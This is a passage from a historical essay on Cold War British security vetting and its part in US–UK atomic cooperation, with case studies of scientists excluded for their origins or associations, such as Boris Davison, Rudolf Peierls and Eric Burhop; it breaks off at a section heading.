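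The best account of the mature system is a 1981 report by the Security Commission, a standing body that investigated security failures. Lomas printed long extracts from it. Positive vetting had begun largely with atomic secrets, but by the time of the report it applied mainly to other kinds. The UK Atomic Energy Authority and British Nuclear Fuels had 9,100 of the 68,000 positively vetted posts, about 13 per cent, and most of the rest were in the armed forces, the Ministry of Defence, the Diplomatic Service and the intelligence agencies.

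The Commission thought that departments had been too ready to demand positive vetting. It was meant for people with regular and constant access to top secret material, but many of the home civil service posts that required it did not really involve such access. Each investigation took three months or more on average and cost at least £700 in fieldwork, compared with about £6 for a negative check. The Commission still wanted to keep positive vetting, because it could reveal character defects that a search of the files would miss.

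The Atomic Energy Authority refused about 1 per cent of candidates, while GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, refused about 8 per cent. The Ministry of Defence refused 125, or 4.6 per cent, of the roughly 2,700 contractors' employees whom it vetted for the first time in 1980. According to *UK*, a short Statewatch report, the government later replaced positive vetting with a Security Check and, for top secret work, a more thorough process called Developed Vetting.

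### How many people vetting turned away

For a long time, the best-known figure for the effect of British vetting was 25 dismissals. The journalist Peter Hennessy obtained it in 1982, and historians used it to argue that Britain had shown great restraint. Lomas has since published far higher figures for negative vetting.

| Period | What the count covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–82 | Officials removed, or considered for removal, on security grounds under the purge procedure | 25 dismissed, 88 transferred, 33 reinstated |
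| 1967 | 233,000 negative vetting cases, including serving staff and applicants | 2,273 or 2,373 staff and 3,790 applicants failed |
| 1980 | Nearly 300,000 negative vetting checks | 540 adverse assessments by MI5, about 3,400 people with relevant convictions |

Lomas's article gives 2,273 staff failures for 1967, while Gonzales's review of Lomas's book gives 2,373. The overall failure rate is about 2.6 per cent with either figure. Calculating separate rates for staff and applicants would require knowing how many of the 233,000 belonged to each group.

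The new figures show that vetting affected many more people than Hennessy thought. Gonzales writes that they demolish his account, but the two counts measure different things. The 25 were officials who lost their jobs under a publicly announced procedure. Even that number may be too low, because Attlee had said that people facing dismissal could sometimes resign instead. The 1967 figures cover secret checks in a single year. People who failed these checks lost access to secrets or did not get a post that required it, but serving officials did not necessarily lose their jobs.

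The 1967 figures also include people with criminal records, whom the purge procedure did not cover. The Security Commission found that convictions accounted for about six in seven failures in 1980. If the proportion was similar in 1967, nearly 900 people failed that year because of something in MI5's files. This rough estimate is about 35 times the number of dismissals Hennessy reported for more than three decades.

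Lomas concludes that there was "no British McCarthyism", and he is clearly right in that Britain had no equivalent of the public accusations that ruined careers in Washington. But Dorothy Bailey at least knew that someone had accused her, and she could answer at a hearing. A British applicant who failed a negative check usually got no explanation and might never learn of the check, so even a case of mistaken identity could go uncorrected. The Security Commission acknowledged this risk in 1981 but recommended keeping the checks secret, because giving reasons could expose MI5's sources.

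## Security standards as a condition of renewed US-British cooperation

Until 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted British clearances without asking how Britain had reached them. Fuchs's arrest ended this practice, but American investigators could not interview the neighbours of every physicist at Harwell, so they had to judge the British system as a whole, including who was vetted, what they were asked and who checked the answers. Officials in Washington came to treat Britain's vetting of its own staff as evidence of whether it could keep American secrets.

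Making security standards a condition of cooperation favoured checks that foreigners could see. MI5 could hardly show the Americans its files, or prove that its officers read them intelligently, but British officials could easily produce a questionnaire or a written rule on interviews. Britain adopted open positive vetting in 1951 largely in the hope of getting American atomic information, though it is doubtful that it got any that way.

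### The modus vivendi of January 1948

The first attempt to restore sharing had little to do with vetting. In August 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan called the United Nations talks on atomic control worthless, and the US government turned back to the wartime Combined Policy Committee. In the bargain that followed, according to Brown, the Americans got more uranium and an end to the Quebec Agreement, which had given Britain a veto over the use of the bomb, and the British got some technical information.

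The United States, Britain and Canada called this arrangement of 7 January 1948 a *modus vivendi*, a working understanding short of a treaty. *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Allied Countries* (Lay, 1953), a set of papers for the National Security Council, lists the nine areas the arrangement opened to exchange, including health and safety, isotopes, reactor materials, the detection of distant nuclear explosions and the design of power reactors. American officials reasoned that the exchanges were compatible with section 10 of the 1946 Act because they served the Act's main purpose, the common defence and security.

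American officials interpreted the list of nine areas for cooperation narrowly. The countries might discuss a listed area, but the United States did not promise to share any particular information about it. The officials ruled out anything directly and primarily about weapons or about plants that made weapons material, so Britain still could not get the plant designs it most wanted. By late 1953 only six of the nine areas were active. The three countries had spent about five years discussing whether to open one of the others, the nuclear properties of the elements, and had begun and then abandoned cooperation on power reactors.

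Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy whom nobody yet suspected, helped to administer these negotiations. The Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) list him in the secretariat that December, and he later told the committee that Britain was going to build atomic weapons. The news started a long argument in Washington over how much to share, especially about making plutonium.

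### The combined programme and the arrest of Fuchs

Because the agreed shares of uranium were due to expire, the Department of State's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (May 1949) recommended consulting congressional leaders and deciding whether Congress would have to act. Congress evidently needed reassurance months before anyone outside a small circle had heard of Fuchs, since that year the Secretary of State assured the joint congressional committee on atomic energy that continuing the existing exchanges would not add to the nine areas of cooperation.

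The talks opened in Washington on 20 September 1949. Three days later Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. According to the Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949), the delegations considered combining their staff, plants, materials and information as fully as possible. They agreed that there would be enough uranium for an expanded American programme, the Canadian programme, two British plutonium reactors and a British enrichment plant. The British added that they believed they could make and test weapons with the resources and information they already had, which was true and also useful in the negotiation.

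The first round ended on 30 September. Attlee told the Commons in November that the round had made good progress and that the talks would resume on the 28th (Hansard (1949)). Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950 and the governments suspended the talks. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, wrote in his memoirs that the talks went into a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office.

Foreign Office historians, however, write in the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020) that the Fuchs case suspended the talks but did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. They add that the Americans knew they had spies of their own, which tempered the accusations against Britain. A good deal of evidence supports them. Brown writes that Fuchs's confession ended the modus vivendi, but Lay shows that its technical exchanges, which the joint congressional committee had endorsed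 in 1951, were still running in December 1953. In 1950, the year of Fuchs's trial, British and American officials also reached the Templer–Burns Agreement, which promised a "full and frank interchange" of classified military information outside certain excepted fields.

So the case did not destroy the existing cooperation, which was modest. The historians' judgement is harder to apply to the cooperation Britain hoped for.

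### What Acheson told Morrison

In September 1951 Herbert Morrison, the British foreign secretary, asked to see Acheson privately in Washington. He mainly wanted a promise that the United States would consult Britain before using the atomic bomb. He also said it would help him greatly at home if the administration promised to try to change the 1946 Act.

According to the American record of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, Acheson replied that this was very hard. He said the administration had twice been "on the verge" of seeking a change, but the Fuchs case had stopped it once and the case of a man with an "Italian name" had stopped it again. He meant Bruno Pontecorvo, a Harwell physicist who had gone to the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1950. Acheson said Congress was now shy of the subject.

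Acheson was in a position to know, and the British ambassador, who had taken part in the 1949 talks, was in the room. But Acheson was also refusing a visitor a favour, and blaming two spies whom Britain had cleared was more tactful than saying that Congress or the Pentagon disliked sharing. Brown thinks there was only a small prospect of a joint programme before Fuchs's arrest. The Fuchs case probably stopped the Americans from asking Congress for an amendment in 1950, but Congress might well have refused it.

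Morrison then raised American complaints about British security. He understood that Washington wanted every British atomic worker to sign a form saying that he was not and never had been a communist, and he doubted that this was useful. The form was nearly useless for finding spies, since Fuchs would have signed it, though it would give an employer simple grounds for dismissal if a signer was later found to have lied. Its greater value was diplomatic, because an American official could describe it to a sceptical senator in one sentence. Morrison's colleagues had accepted much the same logic in August, when they agreed to open positive vetting. Acheson said only that he did not know about the method but that security was vital.

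Britain now had a reason to make its security look good as well as to improve it, and these aims could conflict. Brown reports that the government designed its inquiry into Pontecorvo's disappearance specifically to avoid further damage to the negotiations with Washington. An inquiry with that aim is less likely to find out what went wrong.

### Adequate security becomes a legal test

Congress amended the Act in October 1951, only a few weeks after Acheson had called doing so very difficult, to meet a practical American need. The Commission wanted to exchange information with Canada about processing uranium feed materials and doubted that the law allowed it, so the joint committee sponsored an amendment.

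The amendment permitted exchanges of Restricted Data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but none on designing or making weapons. Each exchange had to go through several steps:

- The Commission had to agree unanimously that the exchange would substantially promote American security, and to judge the other country's security standards for the data adequate.
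- The National Security Council had to make a written recommendation.
- The President had to approve the exchange in writing, after considering how sensitive the data were and how well the other country would protect them.
- The joint committee had to have full information about it for thirty days while Congress was in session.

American officials therefore had to vouch personally for British security. Their names would be on the document approving the exchange if another spy like Fuchs were discovered, so they had good reason to be cautious.

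A British request in 1952 shows the effect of the security condition. In March, during visits by Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, the British submitted a list of questions about the effects of atomic weapons. *U.K. Inquiries on Weapons Effects* (McDaniel, 1953), written for the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes how officials first tried to answer under the health and safety area of the modus vivendi. They found that they could say nothing useful within it, so they began drafting a case under the 1951 amendment. By then the Commission had concluded that it could not certify British security as comparable to American security, and in late 1952 the staff gave up on this paper and others like it. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, also told British representatives from time to time that it could not certify their security as comparable.

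The law required British security standards to be adequate, but the Commission seems to have required them to be comparable to its own. That was a harder test for Britain, which found American methods repugnant.

Britain announced positive vetting in January 1952. That month Churchill went to Washington expecting to shame the Truman administration into giving Britain a fair share of what it had helped to create, but he came home with nothing tangible. By the end of the year the US Atomic Energy Commission had also rejected the new British vetting system.

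By December 1953 there had been one exchange with Britain under the amendment and one with Canada. Lay explains that the Commission could find a country's security adequate for a narrow, self-contained body of information, but would find it very difficult to judge the country's standards adequate as a whole. In practice, limiting information to people who needed to know it made sharing possible where vetting alone had not.

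### Two sets of joint reviews

The United States, Britain and Canada compared their atomic security standards in a series of conferences and visits. The July 1951 conference led Britain to accept open inquiries. Another met in Washington on 15 and 16 May 1952, according to the catalogue entry for the Department of External Affairs' *Memorandum from the Canadian Embassy, Washington DC*. The Commission reached its unfavourable conclusion about Britain within months of that meeting.

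Britain was also taking part in a separate review of classified information in general, with the United States and France. Its members agreed on common standards in June 1951 and met again in the autumn of 1952 to see how far each government had applied them. They spent about a week in each capital, visiting aircraft factories and a Royal Air Force station and hearing about police dogs and the FBI's files. Their report (Tripartite Security Working Group, 1952) contains each country's criticisms of the others.

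The Americans and French thought Britain relied too much on checking names against MI5's files. They wanted positive vetting for nearly everyone with access to top secret information, more field investigations, and written rules on when to conduct them. They also wanted the ordinary file check extended to all civilian government employees and applicants, whether or not they saw secrets. Only the Americans wanted candidates to list their close relatives and swear to their answers. Britain reported that it was vetting people about a third faster than in 1951.

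The British and French found the American system too comprehensive and warned that it might distract from important matters. The Americans had presented their new "reasonable doubt" rule for loyalty cases as an improvement. The criticism of American screening was fair, since so much of the screening fell on people with no access to secrets, and so was the criticism of British file checks, as the Fuchs case had shown. France, which signed both criticisms, had no legal basis for removing communists from secret work.

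Despite these complaints, the United States shared other secrets with Britain. By 1953 its rules allowed the release of military weapons information up to top secret, including research and development, to Britain and Canada. The British officials who received it had been through the same vetting that the Commission would not accept for atomic data. Atomic information may have deserved stricter protection, but the contrast suggests that British vetting was only part of the obstacle. American officials could weigh the risks and benefits of sharing most military secrets themselves, but the law required the Commission's unanimous agreement, a presidential finding and a waiting period in Congress before they could share atomic ones.

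### What separation cost each side

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months after ministers decided to build it. The Americans had taken about three years, from 1942 to 1945, with far greater resources. If American help had brought Britain up to that pace, it would have saved almost three years. But Britain had too little money to match it, so a saving of a year or two is a more reasonable guess.

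A combined programme would probably have saved less money than it first appears. The 1949 talks had allowed for two British reactors and an enrichment plant, so Britain would still have paid for its main plants. But American data would have spared it much of the cost of working out for itself how to build and run them. The duplication also continued after Britain had built its bomb. In November 1953 Gerald Nabarro, an MP, pointed out that Britain and the United States were about to build breeder reactors of similar size, 50,000 and 60,000 kilowatts, at almost the same time (Hansard (1953)).

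Besides the financial cost, Britain found it harder to plan its defence because it did not know the American air plan and could not get answers about weapons effects. American bombers had been stationed there since 1948, which made the country a likely Soviet target.

The United States lost less because it had kept the part of the partnership it needed most, the joint agency through which the three countries bought uranium overseas. In April 1952 the Commission expected to need 9,200 tons of ore a year by 1958, plus a stockpile, and was looking mainly to foreign suppliers for the extra ore, according to the Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the United States Members* (1952). The secrecy rules weakened its bargaining position with those suppliers, who wanted technology in return. Belgium, which controlled the Congo's ore, had a written promise of a fair share in any commercial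 power that came from it, and American officials were unsure whether the Act let them keep that promise. The National Security Council's advisers listed buying uranium among their reasons for sharing more information with allies.

They also wanted to encourage allied research. The United States had cut itself off from British results in the areas it kept closed, though nobody can say what a freer exchange would have produced. The limits on exchange harmed security too. Since 1947 the three countries had met to agree on which atomic facts each could publish, but they could discuss only information that all of them already had. Lay warned that as their programmes diverged, one country might publish something without realising how much it revealed.

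### Why cooperation returned

In December 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy of giving selected allies more atomic information. The policy paper told officials to assume that a very high proportion of it would leak to the Soviet Union. The administration wanted allies to be able to plan for a war with atomic weapons, support the United States in a crisis and keep selling it uranium, and it judged these benefits worth some leakage. Doubts about security still affected what it would share, and it continued to withhold weapons designs and stockpile figures.

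In August 1954, Congress replaced the text of the 1946 Act with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Some cooperation had already resumed under the old law. That February, before the Castle series of hydrogen bomb tests, the Atomic Energy Commission was willing to let Britain have filter papers that American aircraft had used to collect fallout. Britain already had approval to collect its own samples, and the Commission's *UK Participation in Operation Castle* notes that the American papers might reveal less than those samples.

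Britain gained little from the new Act at first. Brown attributes this partly to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who was consistently less willing to share than Eisenhower. In May 1955 a British MP asked how many FBI agents were working in British atomic establishments, and whether the Americans still had any doubts about British security. Nigel Birch, by then Minister of Works, answered that there were no such agents (Hansard (1955)). In April 1956 the Commission approved a list of atomic information that could be shared with Britain and Canada.

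Larger changes in cooperation came after Britain had its own atomic weapons. In the summer of 1956 the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force, whose new bombers were coming into service with a few atomic bombs. The two countries also tentatively agreed to base American Thor missiles in Britain. Negotiations then stopped and resumed for reasons unrelated to vetting. They stopped that autumn when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal against American wishes, and resumed early in 1957 under a new prime minister, Harold Macmillan.

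In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower asking whether the time had come to pool their efforts. Within weeks he visited Washington, where Eisenhower promised to encourage close collaboration between their scientists. Britain tested its first true hydrogen bomb that November. In July 1958 Congress amended the Act again and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored the exchange of weapons information that Britain had sought since the war.

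The 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share weapons designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, so Britain's own progress became a legal condition of the help it wanted. That progress also lowered the risk of sharing, because the United States gave away less to a country that had built hydrogen bombs itself, and it gave Britain something to offer in return. Soviet progress gave Washington a reason to want the exchange, and Sputnik explains why it happened when it did. British vetting did not change enough in 1957 to explain the timing.

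Vetting may still have been necessary for renewed cooperation. Britain extended positive vetting to more posts throughout the 1950s, and American law still required security guarantees from any partner. The discovery of another spy like Fuchs at Harwell in early 1958 could well have stopped Congress from agreeing to cooperate, as Acheson said the Fuchs case had in 1950. Better checks helped Britain avoid a refusal, but the Americans agreed because of Britain's own bombs and Soviet missiles.

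## Exclusion by origin and association: the cost to scientists and laboratories

Britain's effort to look secure to the Americans fell hardest on a small number of its own scientists. MI5 had investigated most of them and did not think they were spies, but officials still kept them from secret papers, blocked their travel or eased them out of their jobs.

A government can distrust someone because of what they have done, whom they know, or where they or their family come from. Suppose three physicists apply for the same secret post. One has taken classified papers home, one has a close friend who is a communist, and one has parents living in Leningrad. By the mid-1950s Britain could refuse all three, though only the first had done anything wrong. The second could drop the friend, but the friendship would stay on record, and the third could do nothing to remove the objection.

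### How association and origin became sufficient

Wartime tolerance of foreign birth and communist friends began to fade after Nunn May's conviction, when MI5 reviewed its files on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or believed to be on the far left, according to Kassimeris and Price. Michael Serpell wrote in November 1946 that a refugee scientist's possible danger to security would now be a prime issue, however valuable his work. Arnold, Harwell's security officer, thought a foreign-born man's outlook depended partly on his years abroad, which officials could not observe. Both men were right to worry about Fuchs, but Nunn May, who had prompted the review, was British by birth, so his case gave MI5 no reason to look harder at foreigners.

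The arrest of Fuchs and the flight of Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell, seemed to justify excluding scientists for their origins or associations. In October 1950 Lord Portal, who ran atomic production at the Ministry of Supply, said that the programme had to "get rid of anyone who is tainted" at a month's notice. Investigators found 18 people at Harwell under some suspicion of communism, including five serious cases. Coldspur's *Liverpool University*, another essay based on MI5 files, reports that by January 1951 two of the five were being transferred on MI5's recommendation. MI5 also counted 100 people of foreign origin in key posts at the Ministry of Supply and the Admiralty, and asked both departments to investigate them further because of their origin alone.

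An investigation could not easily clear a scientist of suspicion. Ronnie Reed, an MI5 officer, pointed out that the only way to be certain of someone's loyalty was to watch them continuously and check their letters and telephone, which was impracticable. Although MI5 could prove that someone was a spy, it could not prove that a foreign-born scientist was loyal, so the doubt raised by their origin remained even after three investigations.

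Written rules later formalised this practice. The terms of reference that Hansard printed in January 1957 covered anyone whose reliability was in doubt because of recent association with communists or their sympathisers. Official guidelines of the 1950s and 1960s, which Lomas quotes in *Crocodiles in the corridors*, held that people of "alien origin" could not have "an inherent loyalty to the United Kingdom", even after long residence, marriage to a Briton or naturalisation.

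Officials had a practical reason to treat recent arrivals differently. Negative vetting relied on British records, which they recognised were useless for someone who had lived in Britain only briefly, unless their home country could help. But some rules excluded people by colour, which concerns about missing records or relatives abroad do not explain. In 1948 several departments, including the Ministry of Supply, which ran Harwell, were using "covert administrative action" to keep out non-white candidates from India and Pakistan. The Admiralty noted that white applicants born in the same countries would present no difficulty. In 1956 GCHQ asked the Civil Service Commission not to send it "coloured" candidates, and its definition included people born in Britain.

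### Boris Davison

Davison's great-grandfather was an Englishman who drove trains in tsarist Russia. The family stayed there but kept its British nationality, and Davison, born in 1908, took a mathematics degree at Leningrad. According to Coldspur, he left for Britain in 1938 because he would not give up his British nationality. He worked on the wartime bomb project under Peierls at Birmingham, then in Canada and for a few weeks at Los Alamos. He joined Harwell in 1947. After Fuchs's arrest, he took over much of Fuchs's most difficult mathematical work, according to TIME's *GREAT BRITAIN*. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, thought nobody outside America knew more about the mathematical theory of the bomb.

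Davison's parents still lived in the Soviet Union. MI5 vetted him in 1947 and found nothing to prevent a clearance. In September 1949, with Fuchs under suspicion, it began opening Davison's mail, and after a year it had again found nothing. Late in 1950 it returned to the case because Sillitoe, its head, feared that the Soviet authorities would use the parents to make Davison hand over secrets or come to work for them. Sillitoe also told Attlee that a person of foreign origin had not necessarily had the upbringing that normally made a British subject loyal. Burgess and Maclean had both had that upbringing, and they fled to Moscow four months later.

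MI5's senior officers wanted to move Davison to a university. Attlee had asked to hear about anyone in a very important post who raised unusual security doubts, and early in 1951 he decided that Harwell needed Davison and should keep him. He accepted responsibility for any political consequences. This was a good way to make the decision, because Attlee weighed Davison's value against a specific risk and could be held to account for the result.

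The investigation continued anyway. MI5 opened Davison's mail again, questioned his friends and colleagues, and sent Skardon, who had obtained Fuchs's confession, to interview him. Davison told Skardon that before he left the Soviet Union the police had tried to recruit him to inform on his colleagues, and that he had refused. He offered to show the authorities his family's letters. Skardon wrote in January 1952 that Davison was behaving "with the utmost propriety". Fuchs's opinion carried little weight by then, but when interviewed in prison he also called Davison probably the most trustworthy person at Harwell.

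Churchill's government was less willing to take the risk. Lord Cherwell, the minister who handled atomic matters, recommended easing Davison out and finding him an "attractive" university post. Davison had said in August 1952 that he wanted to leave, so he may not have resisted much. In the late summer of 1953 he moved to Birmingham to work with Peierls again. On 26 August the *Daily Express* reported that he had been removed and denied access to secrets. He was extremely upset and asked the Ministry of Supply for a statement that he was reliable, but Kassimeris and Price found no sign that it ever issued one.

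Davison left for a post at the University of Toronto in the autumn of 1954. Arnold saw him off at the airport and wrote in his report, "May he now be left in peace". An MI5 official added "and so say all of us" beside it. Davison died in Toronto in 1961, aged 52.

Coldspur still suspects Davison, arguing that the Soviet police would never have let a man refuse to inform and then emigrate, and suggests that he may have passed information under threat. But it has no evidence that he passed anything, and the argument would count against almost anyone who got out of the Soviet Union. Davison had also volunteered the story himself, which would have been odd for a spy.

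His removal did little to reduce the danger that worried MI5. He still knew everything he had learned by 1953, and the Soviet police could threaten his parents just as easily when he lived in Birmingham or Toronto.

### The Skinners and Peierls

Herbert Skinner was head of general physics at Harwell, and his wife Erna had been Fuchs's lover. MI5 had no file on either of them until it began investigating Fuchs in September 1949, when it tapped their telephone. In February 1950, five days after news of Fuchs's arrest became public, Erna's father cabled from New York that he was very ill and wanted to see them. MI5 thought the trip highly undesirable and had Arnold press Herbert to give it up.

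As Skinner was moving to a chair at Liverpool University, one MI5 officer proposed periodic inquiries through sources there about the couple's communist friends, and an occasional visit from MI5 as a deterrent. MI5 kept its file open until at least 1953 but found nothing incriminating. The vetting reports attached "some slight element of risk" only to Skinner's wife, because of her friends, and Harwell kept him as a consultant despite this.

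Peierls fared worse. He was a German-Jewish refugee with a Russian wife, and he had recruited Fuchs, vouched for him and taken him in as a lodger, so MI5 had good reason to investigate him in 1949. It then concluded that he was loyal and unlikely ever to have been a spy, but some officers still thought it would be best for everyone if he gave up his consultancy at Harwell, because they were worried about his communist friends and how the Americans saw him. An MI5 note warned that the FBI was not satisfied that his connection with Fuchs was innocent, and complained that the FBI saw security risks in black and white.

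When Peierls's consultancy came up for renewal in 1957, he learned by letter that "for reasons of administrative convenience" he would no longer see classified documents. Officials called this routine. Peierls later discovered that the reason was American concern about his access, and he resigned because he thought he no longer had Harwell's full confidence. Harwell asked him back in 1960, after the concern had faded. He refused, but returned in 1963.

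He had kept his main job throughout, as head of theoretical physics at Birmingham, and he was later knighted. The allegations continued after the official doubts had ended. In 1979 he won an apology and damages from the publisher of a book that had made damaging statements about him. In 1999, four years after his death, *The Spectator* published an article calling him a Soviet agent. Nobody has produced concrete evidence that he was one.

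### Eric Burhop's passport

Burhop, an Australian-born physicist at University College London, had worked on the wartime bomb project in the United States. In July 1951 he was about to visit Moscow with a group of British scientists when the Passport Office cancelled his passport. The government said that it was in the national interest to discourage atomic scientists who had ever had access to secrets from going to Russia, and that a communist-dominated society was organising the trip (Hansard, 1951).

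In private, William Harpham, the Foreign Office official who recommended the cancellation, gave a different reason. He wrote that the main object was "to be able to show the Americans and our own public" that Britain had done its utmost. Harpham added in the memo, which CNN (2019) reviewed, that Burhop had no recent secrets and had probably already passed on what he knew. Public opinion aside, he thought it arguably would not matter if Burhop did get away.

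Unlike Davison and Peierls, Burhop was suspected of actual spying. The FBI had reported that an unnamed Australian scientist gave American communists everything he knew about the project, and an MI5 officer judged Burhop the most likely of eight candidates. But MI5 never proved its suspicion or questioned him. Officials could not tell him that they thought he was a secret communist, because they had to protect the source of that information, so he had no chance to answer the real case against him.

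The Home Secretary, Chuter Ede, told MPs that the cancellation did not stop Burhop from leaving the country, because a British subject could still leave without a passport (Hansard, 1951). Time reported angry questions from both Labour and Conservative members. The government soon returned the passport on a condition, though accounts of it differ. According to CNN, Burhop had to promise not to visit the Soviet Union; according to Kassimeris and Price, he had to promise to consult the Foreign Office first. He later worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and joined the Royal Society in 1963.

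Other scientists had trouble for milder reasons. In 1953 the Foreign Office withdrew an invitation for the Bristol physicist C. F. Powell to lecture at German universities, because of his links with the peace movement.

### The reported rule at Harwell

In August 1953 the *Daily Express* reported that Harwell would now recruit only scientists who were "British born of British parents". Such a rule would have allowed Harwell to recruit Nunn May but not Fuchs, Peierls, Davison or Otto Frisch, the Austrian-born physicist who had worked out with Peierls in 1940 that a uranium bomb was feasible.

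Kassimeris and Price cite only the *Express* for the rule, and the newspaper was campaigning on the subject. A *Sunday Express* story from December 1952 turned out to be unreliable. It reported that Davison had been passed over as Fuchs's successor because of his background, and that six other people had been passed over because they were foreign-born. Coldspur found that a physicist, Maurice Pryce, had planted the story to distract attention from a different security case.

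The government described a more flexible policy. In a debate printed in Hansard (1964), the Treasury minister Niall MacDermot said that people of foreign origin could see secret papers if the benefit to the country outweighed the risk, and that departments judged each case on its merits. He was speaking 11 years after the *Express* report, and about the whole civil service, so his statement does not rule out an earlier, stricter rule at Harwell. Harwell probably had a strong preference for British-born recruits, which the newspaper reported as a ban.

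The evidence is better for people who already had jobs. In December 1964 an MP asked how many civil servants and government atomic scientists had been moved from their posts in the previous 14 years because they were foreign-born or had relatives behind the Iron Curtain. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, answered "Twelve, Sir", according to Hansard (1964). He defended the practice and accepted that someone might lose access for reasons "he cannot himself help".

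Twelve people in 14 years is a small number, but it excludes applicants whom departments turned down and probably a consultant like Peierls, who resigned. It also does not show whether the twelve found comparable work. In April 1954 the government refused to promise civil service jobs to staff whom the planned Atomic Energy Authority might dismiss as security risks. Its spokesman in the Commons accepted that for some time the Authority would have few sections without classified work to which it could transfer such staff (Hansard, 1954).

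Brian Flowers, who eventually succeeded Fuchs at Harwell, called the case a "dreadful morale breaker". His wife, Mary Flowers, wrote in a memoir that security there tightened almost to the point of panic in the early 1950s, and that anyone ever seen reading the communist *Daily Worker* seemed to be marked for life. Some members of the theoretical division moved to administrative jobs and others left for good.

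These accounts are mostly recollections, some written decades later, and they mix damage from Fuchs's spying with damage from the security checks. Norris Bradbury, who had worked with Fuchs at Los Alamos, said the case made scientists ask for the first time whom they could trust. Fuchs caused that distrust, and gentler vetting would not have prevented it, but the fear that Mary Flowers described came from the checks.

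### Condon, Qian and the American theorists

American scientists faced similar suspicions much more publicly. The physicist Edward Condon directed the National Bureau of Standards and had helped draft McMahon's bill. On 1 March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) shows that the committee relied on his friendships with foreigners and left-wingers and on his membership of a society that exchanged published research with the Soviet Union. It did not accuse him of any improper act.

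The committee quoted an FBI letter saying that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy. It left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that the contacts had anything to do with spying. His department's loyalty board had cleared him a week before the report appeared, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in July after two FBI investigations, according to Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948).

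Like Davison, Condon continued to face difficulties after being cleared. The loyalty programme's new "reasonable doubt" standard meant another review in 1951, and that August he left the government for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works. In June 1954 he got a clearance for a Navy project there, but the Navy revoked it in October after the press reported the clearance. Condon pointed out that four boards had cleared him, but in December he gave up. New York University then withdrew an offer to head its physics department, amid rumours that it would lose federal money, and a trustee who was also a Navy official blocked a permanent post at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1956 Washington University in St Louis hired him. Wang concludes that he suffered no long-term loss of employment, though a friend said he was never as cheerful again.

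Suspicion could pass from one scientist to another. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the board in Oppenheimer's case cited Condon's pressure on him to take back testimony against a third physicist, Bernard Peters, as evidence that Oppenheimer was open to coercion.

The historian David Kaiser found that suspicion extended to a whole profession. His lecture slides *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War* (2007) report that theoretical physicists were the scientists most often targeted, with more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954. All of them had some connection to Oppenheimer, but Kaiser thinks this does not fully explain the accusations. Until about 1948, politicians and journalists mostly described the atomic secret as industrial know-how, such as how to build and run the plants. From 1948 they increasingly described it as formulas and blueprints, which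 theorists seemed to hold. The government's official history of the bomb had encouraged this mistake in 1945. It could include only what would not help anyone build a weapon, which was largely theory, so theorists appeared to have built the bomb.

Theorists such as Fuchs could carry valuable designs in their heads, but a few spies among the more than 125,000 people the Manhattan Project had employed were poor evidence about an entire branch of physics. After Fuchs's arrest, however, it was easy to treat him as typical. In 1956 a federal judge inferred from other cases in his court that the younger generation of pure physicists had succumbed to communist propaganda.

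Qian Xuesen's case shows the most serious way exclusion could backfire. Qian, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had helped to found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had advised the American military. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance over allegations that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to return to China, officials detained him. They ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, after talks between the two governments about Americans held in China, and went on to lead China's missile programme.

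The United States certainly lost Qian's work, and China gained it. It is harder to say how much sooner China had missiles because of him, since it also had Soviet help and other trained engineers. He might not have stayed in America for good even if he had kept his clearance, but losing it gave him a strong reason to go.

Suspicion also restricted scientists' travel. By the early 1950s, Wang writes, American scientists who openly challenged Cold War orthodoxy ran a growing risk that the State Department would deny them the right to travel. Foreign scientists could have trouble entering the United States. American authorities refused Peierls a visa, but MI5 later supplied a vetting report that enabled him to attend a conference in Chicago. The Americans were therefore willing to accept British assurances about him, at least for this purpose.

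### The officials' case for exclusion

MacDermot told MPs that people of foreign origin might be "liable to pressure" through relatives behind the Iron Curtain. A completely loyal person might give way if the police threatened his mother, so this argument does not depend on prejudice about foreigners. Davison's story showed that the Soviet police did try to recruit scientists. The argument concerns access to secrets, so it justifies keeping someone from secret papers but not damaging their reputation or stopping them from travelling.

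The argument that scientists could be coerced through threats to their relatives is weak because it describes only what might happen. Fuchs and Nunn May spied out of conviction, and nobody had threatened their families. A rule based on relatives would have missed Nunn May and excluded many people who would never have spied.

Officials also feared that another scandal would damage relations with Washington. MI5 worried that Davison might "do a Pontecorvo on us" and that the congressional committee on atomic energy would then block closer cooperation. The fear was realistic, given what Acheson had told Morrison about the Fuchs and Pontecorvo cases. If one defection could deprive Britain of years of American help, a small chance of it was worth taking seriously, and moving one mathematician to a university was a small sacrifice.

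The argument is much weaker for Peierls. By 1957 MI5 had investigated him repeatedly and thought him loyal, so the danger was mainly that the Americans would object to him. Once officials act on an ally's suspicions, further evidence of innocence helps only if the ally accepts it. Peierls could not try to persuade the Americans, because nobody had told him that they were the problem.

### What the laboratories lost

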